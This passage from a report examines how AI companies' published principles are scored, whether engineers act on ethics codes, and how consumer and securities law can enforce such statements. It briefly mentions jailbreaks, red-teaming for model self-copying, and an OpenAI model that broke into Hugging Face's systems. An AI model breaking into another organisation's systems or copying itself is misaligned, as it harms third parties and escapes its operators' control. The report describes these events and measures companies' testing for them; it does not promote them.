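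Meta earned the point for its partnerships, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit helpful steps even when a company also did things that undermined those steps. This makes the scoring more consistent, but a point does not establish that children are safer overall.

A point also does not prove that the commitment changed anything. Salesforce earned its point for its role in a technology task force on child sexual abuse material, but the researchers' source for that role dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed.

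### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off, came last with four points, or 13%. The average was 53%, though the paper's abstract gives 52%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
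| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses) | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The average depends on how Palantir is counted, since the researchers do not consider it a developer of frontier models. They gave it full marks by default in their detailed results but counted it as a zero in the abstract, which lowers the average to 17% and raises the number of companies scoring zero to 11. Among the developers, only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats to its models.

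The low score for rewarding outsiders is partly due to the scoring method. Companies promised either to set up new rewards for reporting flaws or to include AI in their existing "bug bounty" programmes. The researchers scored each option separately, so Google received half marks for adding AI to its existing programme, although either option would have fulfilled the promise. If either had earned full marks, the average would have been 50%.

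Even 50% might overstate how well the companies did. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer in 2024 that under such vague wording, even a bounty programme that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies". The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk listed in the commitments. Microsoft and Meta fell short partly because the researchers found no evidence that either company tested whether its models could copy themselves. Stein-Perlman had found the same gap. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

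No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers gave OpenAI no credit for it because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations and impact. The researchers read this loose promise strictly, which fits poorly with their lenient reading of "protecting children".

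The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership itself earned companies two points for sharing information, but that explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap. Earlier signatories also did better, with the first seven averaging 69% and the next eight 45%. The second group had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

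### Scoring what companies publish

The main objection to the study is that it measures disclosure, so a company that does the work without describing it scores low. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero on red-teaming because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Adobe, Apple and IBM also reported some internal red-teaming and received no points for it. A company may have a good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, since a detailed account could help a thief.

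OpenAI, by contrast, earned full marks for red-teaming, largely because of the documentation for its o1 model. But Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the internal testing of another model, GPT-4o, into one week. A whistleblower said, "We basically failed at the process." Wang and colleagues also credited OpenAI with extending its bug bounty to problems with its models, citing a 2023 document, while Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that the bounty excluded them.

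Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence, and that only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made these promises publicly and spoke in favour of transparency. Using only the companies' own disclosures also lets each company control its score. At least one company met each of the indicators on model weight security, so the others could probably reveal more without endangering themselves.

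This is a good answer to a company that complains about a low score, but the scores still do not measure conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Ten companies may have guarded their weights poorly, or guarded them well and said little about it, and the study cannot distinguish between the two.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveyed companies to supplement the public evidence for its July 2026 safety index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies did not respond, and that three of those four (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received failing grades. Not responding may have lowered their grades, or companies with little to report may be less likely to respond.

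### Companies that judged themselves

Eight of the 16 companies published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence of compliance, but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

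Meta's reading makes some sense, because information available to everyone is also available to governments and rival companies. But the commitment includes sharing attempts to get around safeguards, and publishing a method that works would help future attackers. Nobody had the authority to decide which reading was correct. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, so a company could declare on its own judgement that it had met them, and no official body would contradict it.

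The researchers recommend that companies publish a standard report, perhaps six months after signing, that lists what they did on each commitment. They praise Anthropic for already publishing a similar web page.

### One text for different businesses

The July text used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon to define the industry frontier, and many of its promises assume that a signatory trains its own powerful models. Some signatories, however, mainly built products on other companies' models or sold services to the companies that trained them.

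Palantir is the clearest example of a company that the commitments fit poorly. Half of its 14 points came from promises that did not apply to it. It received three points for protecting the weights of frontier models, which it did not develop, and four for labelling audio and images, which its flagship system did not generate. Seven other companies received all four labelling points by default, which helped make labelling the highest-scoring commitment. The eight companies whose models did produce audio or images averaged 84% on labelling.

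Scale AI tests other developers' models and had red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers gave it no credit for that because they were scoring what each company did with its own systems. This testing may have made widely used models safer without raising Scale AI's score.

The mismatch also affects engineers. An engineer who builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot restrict access to weights she does not have. She can test the tool on realistic applications and tell customers where it fails, and commitments written for her employer's role would include both. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for each company or each layer of the supply chain. They cite the White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

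### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he issued a replacement that effectively ended the Biden order's safety-testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The companies' commitments were separate from the Biden order, so revoking it did not cancel them. But the Biden administration, which had promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, was no longer in office.

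Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its transparency hub in early 2025, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. It left up its commitments on image-based sexual abuse. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour the 2023 promises, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In the July 2026 version of its commitments page, Anthropic relates its practices to several other agreements, including the G7's code of conduct and the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The notes beside those practices do not cite the 2023 commitments, but this does not mean Anthropic has abandoned them.

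By 2026 the Trump administration had become more worried about powerful models. Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump published a new voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments.

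Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the new accord has four points and focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". CBS News also uses the phrase "morally binding" in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The 2023 commitments had no penalty for breaking them, and the phrase does not add one. The audits could be an improvement, particularly for protecting model weights, because an auditor can inspect a company's defences without revealing them to potential thieves. For that to work, the auditor must be free to report a failure, and someone outside the company must receive the report.

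## What engineers do with written principles

A company's principles affect a product only if the people who build it act on them. Scores based on what companies publish, like those for the White House commitments, cannot measure whether engineers do. So researchers have studied engineers directly, mostly through interviews and surveys and rarely through experiments.

### A direct test of a code of ethics

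One experiment directly tested whether written principles change engineers' decisions, though it used a professional code instead of a company's principles. The computing association ACM had just updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision about software, and asked what they would do. Some participants first received the code and were explicitly told to consider it. The rest formed a control group.

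The ACM's code had no observable effect. "There was no significant difference in the results," Emerson Murphy-Hill said in a 2018 news release from NC State, the researchers' university. He still thought it admirable of the ACM to keep its code up to date, but wondered what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

Participants read the ACM code once, shortly before saying what they would do in an invented situation. Their answers had no effect on their deadlines, bonuses or friendships with colleagues. No employer was enforcing the code either, whereas a company can promote engineers who follow its principles or dismiss those who ignore them. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cited found that codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them, so the ACM result may not apply to a company that enforces its principles.

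The experiment's conditions also made the code more likely to influence decisions than it would be at work. Participants had it fresh in their minds and knew they were supposed to use it, whereas an engineer may not have looked at her company's principles since her first week.

The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. As a rough guide, suppose the 168 participants had split evenly between the two groups and answered each scenario yes or no. The researchers would probably have noticed if the code had raised the share of ethical answers to one scenario from 50% to 70%, but would very likely have missed a rise to 55%. A large effect is still unlikely, because it would probably have shown up in at least one of the 11 scenarios.

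*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* cites the experiment and several other studies as evidence that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. One possible reason is that such codes give too little practical direction, a complaint that *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) traces through earlier research. If so, more detailed guidance might work better. Most later research has looked at companies that provide some.

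### What 161 studies of practice found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build AI in companies. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They recorded each study's methods and findings without using generative AI, then grouped the findings into themes.

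Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, followed by surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. The research is therefore quite good evidence of what practitioners think gets in their way, but weak evidence that any particular policy or tool changes what they build. If staff test more often after their company introduces a fairness checklist, the checklist may be the cause, but so may another change, such as the manager hiring more testers.

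Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published papers that qualified for the review. They know the field well, but they have some interest in concluding that the industry's efforts are maturing. They do reach that conclusion, although much of what they report is unflattering to companies.

| Subject | Studies up to 2022 | Studies since 2023 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
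| Fairness testing | Rare, and often prompted by a scandal or one keen employee | Established procedures at many companies | Too little time for more than superficial tests |
| Documentation | Often missing | A performance target for some staff | Can turn into form-filling |
| Toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn | Little known | In regular use, often customised | Users misread the results |
| Specialist posts | Mostly self-appointed advocates | Dedicated roles | Understaffed and sometimes insecure |

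Awareness has also grown. In the earlier studies, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some found bias in their models only "by happenstance". In the later ones, even people with no formal role in responsible AI could explain why it mattered. The most convincing evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Most of the other comparisons are between different people in different companies. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

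More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including some whose job is responsible AI, lack the necessary expertise or training. In a 2023 study led by Balayn, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. An engineer who did this with the hiring model described earlier could truthfully report equal error rates and never mention the gap in selection rates. In an earlier study led by Deng, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, but other information, such as a career break, can still reveal it.

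More than 120 papers also mention that companies give this work too little support, and more than 100 find that the available policies and tools are too abstract for daily use. These counts do not show what share of companies have these problems, but executives and teams both describe difficulty applying abstract guidance. Deng and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, whose organisations struggled to apply large technology companies' guidelines because they did not correspond to stages of development. At the multinational that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, teams had fairness tools and a charter of principles but could not connect the two. They asked "Which RAI metrics matter for this use case?" and often got no clear answer.

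*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that companies had not turned ethical guidelines into working procedures. The researchers drew on seven interviews and 51 survey responses, then checked their conclusion with four industry experts. The sample weakens this evidence because they recruited largely through their own contacts and online forums, and about half the survey respondents worked in software development generally.

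More practical guidance has had a better reception. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, written for designers and product teams, revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. A designer deciding what a screen should show can use a guidebook like this much more easily than a sentence about fairness.

Most of the 161 studies are about older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where work moves faster and the stakes may be higher. Engineers there may not behave like the data scientists in the existing studies.

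### "There are no responsible AI concerns for this project"

Some engineers never try to interpret a principle because they think it does not apply to them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, found this at a technology organisation that had invested heavily in responsible AI, including a governance team, assessment templates, training and personal coaching. Between April and November 2023, the researchers sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, totalling about 22 hours, and held five interviews and two informal conversations.

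In the project meetings the researchers attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. Teams consistently treated it as less pressing than client deadlines. When the researchers asked one data scientist directly about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Another data scientist, filling in a design template, skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. Another practitioner said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. One team completed its templates only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied.

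Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Most well-known stories about biased AI involve race or gender, so a team whose model uses neither may conclude that it has nothing to worry about, and overlook privacy, safety and harm to other groups. They acknowledge that this is a guess. They also saw only one organisation, mostly in meetings, and relied on notes because they could not record. But they watched people at work, which very few of the 161 reviewed studies involved, and what people do in a meeting is better evidence than what they tell an interviewer about their values.

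### Passing the duty along

Other engineers accept that a product raises an ethical question but think somebody else should answer it. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, build or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. One developer said that ethics was a matter for the "applicator" of a technology, because its creator cannot know how people will use it. A participant who gathered intelligence from the dark web described several layers of validation and left the final decision to the courts.

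The developer has a point, since nobody can foresee every use of a general tool. But some choices are hard to undo later. For example, some systems look for trafficking in online escort advertisements using features that also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A police officer who receives only a risk score may not know which features produced it, and a court will see only the cases that the police pursue. The person who chose the features is better placed than the officer or the court to notice this overlap.

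Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on work by David Widder, Dawn Nafus and others, describe how supply chains and outsourcing spread accountability across organisations. A machine-learning engineer they interviewed compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and imagined a developer saying "I am just using someone else's component". This is the many-hands problem as it looks to a contributor who can see how small her part is.

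Passing the duty along is not always an evasion because, as Deng and colleagues point out, information is divided in the same way as the work. The maker of a general model may have no data on how people use the products built with it, while the company that sells those products may know little about how the model works. If the employer holds the group labels needed to test the hiring tool for bias and only the supplier can change the model, neither can find and correct bias alone.

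### Deadlines, careers and the power to stop

An engineer who thinks a principle applies to her still needs time to act on it. Deng and colleagues report that product teams usually set the timetable, and that people checking for bias or privacy problems have to work within it. Participants in two of the studies they reviewed, by Lancaster and others in 2024 and Smith and others in 2025, said unreasonable time limits left them able to do only surface-level tests. In many other studies, practitioners met resistance from managers when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some of their colleagues had chosen other projects where they could get more resources.

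Nahar and colleagues attended meetings where they saw client deadlines come first. This is independent support for the complaint that companies underfund responsible AI, which people who work on it may be inclined to make anyway. Small companies seem to have the hardest time. Deng and colleagues report that founders and staff at start-ups often recognised the value of testing for bias, but did little of it because they were under so much pressure to keep the company alive.

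When a company doesn't set time aside for this work, it falls to individuals who care about it. In a 2023 paper on how the risks of the work fall on individuals, Ali and colleagues called these people "ethics entrepreneurs". According to Do-Ngoc and Carmel's summary, the paper found that they are often only partly connected to the company's main decisions. Many studies in the Deng review describe burnout among practitioners who go beyond their formal roles, and some describe insecure jobs. At the multinational, the influence of the group's principles on a business unit depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether the unit had a local champion, so it could end when one person changed jobs.

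Engineers also differ in how freely they can object. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite 2024 research by Widder and colleagues, which found that the "license to critique" is unevenly distributed within development teams. An engineer who is free to criticise a release may still have no power to stop it. Nguyen and colleagues call it "nominal responsibility" when someone is formally responsible for a system but has no authority to intervene. It came up in only three passages of their interviews, so they have little evidence of how it arises, but the idea is useful. If a company makes an engineer responsible for fairness but lets the sales director set the release date, the engineer will have to answer for a decision she could not make.

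A review body could make the decision for the engineer. Google's cloud committees did this when they turned down credit-scoring products. But Deng and colleagues found that formal review boards with outside members are still rare and often lack clear authority or money. The multinational often had no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and its units could deal with problems after release without telling anyone else. An engineer in the hotel business could therefore repeat a mistake that the retail business had already fixed.

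### Standards that practitioners have not met

Engineers face all these obstacles only if they know what the rules are, and not everyone Nguyen and colleagues interviewed did. Their 27 interviews came from a broader project on accountability. Thirteen were with people in technical roles such as AI engineers, seven with legal specialists and seven with people who study AI's social side. The interviewees averaged six years' experience in AI, and 26 of the 27 held a master's degree or doctorate.

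The researchers coded 248 interview passages, 20 of which were about what they call "criteria disengagement". By this they mean that people who build AI do not know about existing standards and professional guidelines, such as those of the ACM and IEEE, have had no contact with them, or have never turned them into anything they could apply. None of the 15 academic papers in their literature review discussed this. Scholars wrote much more about companies that portray AI as too complex to govern, a subject that practitioners hardly raised.

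The evidence is thin, because one talkative interviewee can supply several passages, the original interviews were not designed to ask about this, and one researcher did all the initial coding. But not knowing about existing standards would be a very basic obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly conclude that a new standard achieves little if its intended users have never heard of the old ones.

This is compatible with the growing awareness in the Deng review, because Deng and colleagues count practitioners as aware if they recognise that responsible AI exists and matters to their organisation. An engineer can believe that fairness is important and still be unable to name a document that sets out what to do about it. The ACM experiment did not test whether participants knew of such a document, because the researchers gave them the code of ethics.

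### Whether "gap" is the right word

Most of these researchers describe a gap between a company's principles and what its engineers do, and look for the reason. Do-Ngoc and Carmel think this description is mistaken because it treats a principle as having a settled meaning that people then carry out well or badly. In their view, people find out what a principle requires of them only when they have to choose data, define categories and decide what a system may infer.

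They chose anti-trafficking work because the people in it broadly share a commitment to ending exploitation, so indifference is a less likely explanation when they disagree. The participants disagreed sharply about privacy. One participant's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims, and designed it assuming that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity, and has a button for leaving quickly. The participant who worked with dark-web data saw privacy mainly as a duty to secure data already collected, and was willing to use personal data as far as necessary to find exploitation. Both could claim to follow a written principle of "respect privacy", so it would not have settled their disagreement.

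Some of the most important ethical choices looked like technical ones. A team building a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that photographs carried "too much risk of harm" to the workers and left them out. Reviewers who checked the finished tool against a list of principles would find no photographs to assess, and might never learn that the team had made its main privacy decision months earlier while discussing how to match records.

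In place of one gap, Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which a concern can disappear, each with its own remedy:

| What happens to the concern | Example from the interviews | Remedy they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | An investigator had almost nothing to say when asked about profiling by nationality | Involve people with other knowledge, including those affected, in defining the problem |
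| Something else outweighs it | A specialist in supply-chain software said that revenue had to come first | Record the trade-off, who made it and why |
| Nobody can act on it, or everyone passes it on | A researcher lacked the money and contacts to work with a tool's intended users | Provide resources and authority, and settle who is responsible |
| It influences a design but not what people use | A model meant to protect vulnerable people saw little uptake | Check which decisions survived into the working system |

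They are right about values such as privacy and fairness. More training on the principle "avoid unfair bias", or a sterner reminder of it, would not have helped the engineer working on the hiring model choose a fairness measure.

The argument works less well for requirements. The data scientist in the Nahar study skipped a section of the form that required definite information on fairness, and "gap" describes that well. Some of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's own examples also look like ordinary gaps, such as the researcher who knew what responsible development required but lacked the resources to do it. Their evidence consists of 14 people's accounts of their own work. They did not observe what those people built or interview survivors, and findings from a field full of committed people may not apply to a company that sells advertising.

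A company could also misuse the argument that engineers always work out the meaning of a principle in practice. It could say that whatever its engineers did was its interpretation, and no outsider could ever show a breach. Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not suggest this. They want teams to write down which concerns they considered, what they rejected and who decided, which would make a breach easier to establish. The next engineer could also learn from this record why the tool has no photographs before somebody suggests adding them.

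### What seems to help

The best evidence for a remedy comes from a small experiment by Nahar and colleagues. They recruited 29 practitioners with advertisements about evaluating AI models in general, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about ethics. Each participant listed possible harms from one of their own projects, using a form modelled on Microsoft's impact assessment. Participants worked without help on the first task, and for the second the researchers randomly gave each of them either ordinary AI-written stories about harm from the system or "sticky stories" designed to be concrete, severe and surprising.

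One memorable story is about a model that schedules lift maintenance. The model learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and postpones its repairs, until the one employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. Nobody who built such a model would have found race or gender in the data.

| Type of story in second task | Average time, first task | Average time, second task | New categories of harm in second task |
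|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The change was most interesting among people who began as sceptics. One participant, who worked on code generation, dismissed responsible AI at first and listed no harms, but after reading the stories accepted that a code-generation model could be biased against code written in languages other than English. The five participants who were already enthusiasts behaved much the same with either type of story.

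But the researchers measured the harms that participants typed into a form with a facilitator present, not whether any product became safer. Participants could ask for more stories, so some of the extra time may have gone on reading, and one person spent 31 minutes on five stories. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. Those who had read sticky stories described more changes to their work, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection. However, nine replies are too few to support a conclusion, and people who had done nothing had less reason to answer.

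The ACM experiment gives this some weak support. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website about software engineering research, notes that participants who knew a news story about a type of misconduct were less likely to say they would do it themselves. The sample was very small, and developers who follow such news may be more careful to begin with. The data scientists in the Nahar study had heard plenty of news about biased AI but thought it had nothing to do with them. Stories probably help most when they closely resemble the decision the engineer is about to make.

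Evidence for other remedies comes mainly from practitioners' own accounts. Some studies in the Deng review found that people kept up tedious documentation when it counted towards their performance targets. Nguyen and colleagues cite related research suggesting that rewards encourage developers to take the initiative on accountability, while heavy sanctions can discourage them. Nineteen of the 161 studies proposed tools for a particular application, industry or stage of development, many of them designed with practitioners. Users tended to like these tools, but people often like a tool they helped to design, and their approval doesn't show that it helps them build fairer models.

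Time and a clear mandate also seem to matter. The team that rejected photographs credited the "luxury of time" it had at a research institute. Another of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants worked with data about trafficking victims and kept it from the police. That refusal was easier to defend because the unit's official purpose was protection. Refusing is much easier for an engineer whose job description includes the power to withhold data than for one who has to rely on a value statement.

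Practitioners also report that managers take responsible AI more seriously when they expect regulation or when customers ask for it. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Deng and colleagues link this to data-protection law, which is a plausible explanation, though people may also find privacy easier to understand than explainability.

Companies could learn much more than outside researchers can. Microsoft, for example, reviews enough AI products and features each year to run a proper experiment. It could give half of the teams, chosen at random, a story about their own product or an extra week for testing. Reviewers who did not know which teams had received it could then count the problems each team fixed before release.

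## When law gives company principles force

A company's principles are not a contract with the public, so people generally can't sue the company merely for breaking them. But what a company writes about itself can still fall under consumer law, which forbids misleading customers, and securities law, which forbids misleading investors. Newer AI laws require the largest developers to manage certain risks, and California can penalise them for ignoring their own published safety rules. An engineer who reports a breach of the principles has some protection, which depends mainly on whether the company has also broken a law.

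### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main American law on misleading customers, bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and customers cannot sue under it themselves. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) listed three elements:

- **Likely to mislead:** a company makes a claim, omits something or does something that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
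- **Reasonable consumer:** the claim would mislead someone acting reasonably. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
- **Material:** the claim is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims as material if they significantly involve safety.

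Suppose the company selling the hiring tool tells employers "We are committed to fairness in everything we do" and "We test every release for differences in selection rates". If it has released three versions without testing them, its own records will show that the testing claim is false. An employer could reasonably have chosen the tool because of that claim, so all three elements are probably present. The fairness claim is much harder to challenge because the FTC would have to establish what a reasonable employer understands by "fairness", then show that the company fell short of it. The company could also call the phrase puffery, an exaggerated boast that ordinary customers don't take seriously, which the FTC generally does not pursue.

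Vague wording does not fully protect a company. When a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that the phrase was puffery, the FTC disagreed because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable. The FTC also considers the overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for children, it could not count on a warning in its terms of service. An opinion can also be deceptive if the company doesn't honestly hold it, so phrases such as Google's "we believe" may be risky.

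Section 5 does not generally stop a company from changing its principles. Google could remove its weapons exclusion in 2025 without deceiving people who read the new version. If it had secretly built missile guidance while the exclusion was still on its website, the FTC could have challenged the exclusion as a false claim. Google could still have argued that the exclusion did not affect anyone's choice of email service.

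### Everalbum's broken promises

In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The company had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, it gave that choice only to users in three US states and the European Union. For everyone else the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It used faces from users' photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to businesses.

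Both promises were specific enough for the FTC to check them against what the software did. If Everalbum had promised only to "respect privacy," it could have argued that it did so by storing the photos securely.

The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos it should already have deleted, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos, but it did not include a fine. For an AI company, losing a model could be much worse than a fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties if the company then violates the resulting order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

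### The FTC's 2026 inquiries

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. News of the investigation came one day after AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

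On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas cover documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). FTC staff could use these documents to compare what each company told customers with what it did. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

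The FTC went further on 26 October and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. At that point the FTC was still gathering evidence and had not charged either company as a result of the inquiry.

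The FTC may be able to bring a case even when a company has not broken a promise. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the immediate victim was another company, not a customer who had relied on OpenAI's word. The FTC could try to show that such conduct was unfair. It would have to prove that the injury was substantial, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. Such a case would punish carelessness but do little to make companies keep their principles.

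The agency can also choose whom to pursue, and a regulator that favours or dislikes particular companies can enforce a promise against one while ignoring the same kind of promise from another. Curi writes that the agency's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. Anthropic had already fought the administration in court over its limits on military use.

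States have their own consumer protection laws and don't have to wait for the FTC. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The allegation is similar to the example of the advertisement and the small print.

### Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics

Shareholders who sue for securities fraud must show, among other things, that the company knowingly or recklessly made a material false or misleading statement, and that they lost money because of it. Puffery is a common defence here too, because American courts dismiss claims based on statements too vague or aspirational for a reasonable investor to rely on.

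The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to a corporate code of ethics in *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017). Hewlett-Packard (HP) had strengthened its code after a 2006 scandal in which investigators working for the company obtained directors' and journalists' phone records under false pretences. Its chief executive and chairman, Mark Hurd, publicly promoted the new standards. In 2010 a contractor accused him of sexual harassment. HP's investigation found that he had broken its code of conduct but not its harassment policy. The violations included inaccurate expense reports that concealed his relationship with the contractor. Hurd resigned and HP's share price fell.

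A pension fund sued on behalf of shareholders, arguing that HP's statements about its high ethical standards were false because the man promoting them was breaking them. It also argued that after praising its own ethics, HP should have disclosed his conduct.

The court rejected both arguments, and the shareholders lost before any trial. It considered a code of ethics "inherently aspirational" because it describes how people should behave and does not imply that they all do. Securities and stock-exchange rules effectively required HP to have a code, so treating every violation as fraud would have punished companies for adopting one. Because promoting the code did not imply that Hurd was following it, HP's silence about his conduct did not make its earlier statements misleading.

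AI principles resemble HP's code in most respects, but no stock exchange requires a company to publish them. A company that voluntarily makes a statement about its AI to attract investors might therefore have a slightly weaker defence than HP. This could soon matter to Anthropic, which was presenting itself to investors in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### The incentive to write vaguely

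Suppose one developer writes that it "strives to test its models thoroughly" and does very little testing. A rival writes that it tests every model for 12 hazards before release, but knowingly skips one of them. The rival has done far more testing, yet it has given shareholders a much clearer false statement to sue over. Its lawyer now has good reason to replace "12 hazards" with "appropriate testing" in its next set of principles.

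Legal risk does not explain all the vagueness in AI principles. There is no direct evidence that the HP decision changed how companies write them, and companies have other reasons to be vague, such as disagreement among the drafters or uncertainty about future products. After the decision, Anthropic set deadlines for its evaluations and OpenAI published its 35-second limit, so the legal risk did not stop either of them from being precise. Precision also has commercial value, because a hospital choosing an AI supplier will learn more from test results than from a page of values.

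The decision also gives less protection than it may appear to. A company that honestly expects to meet a specific target and then misses it has not committed fraud. But the wording of a code can still mislead investors if it conflicts with serious allegations about the company's conduct. In 2018 a federal court in New York allowed a claim against the jeweller Signet, which had said it made employment decisions "solely on merit", a statement definite enough to be false. The shareholders alleged that executives had made women's careers depend on accepting sexual demands. Signet later settled the case for $240 million.

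### California's SB 53

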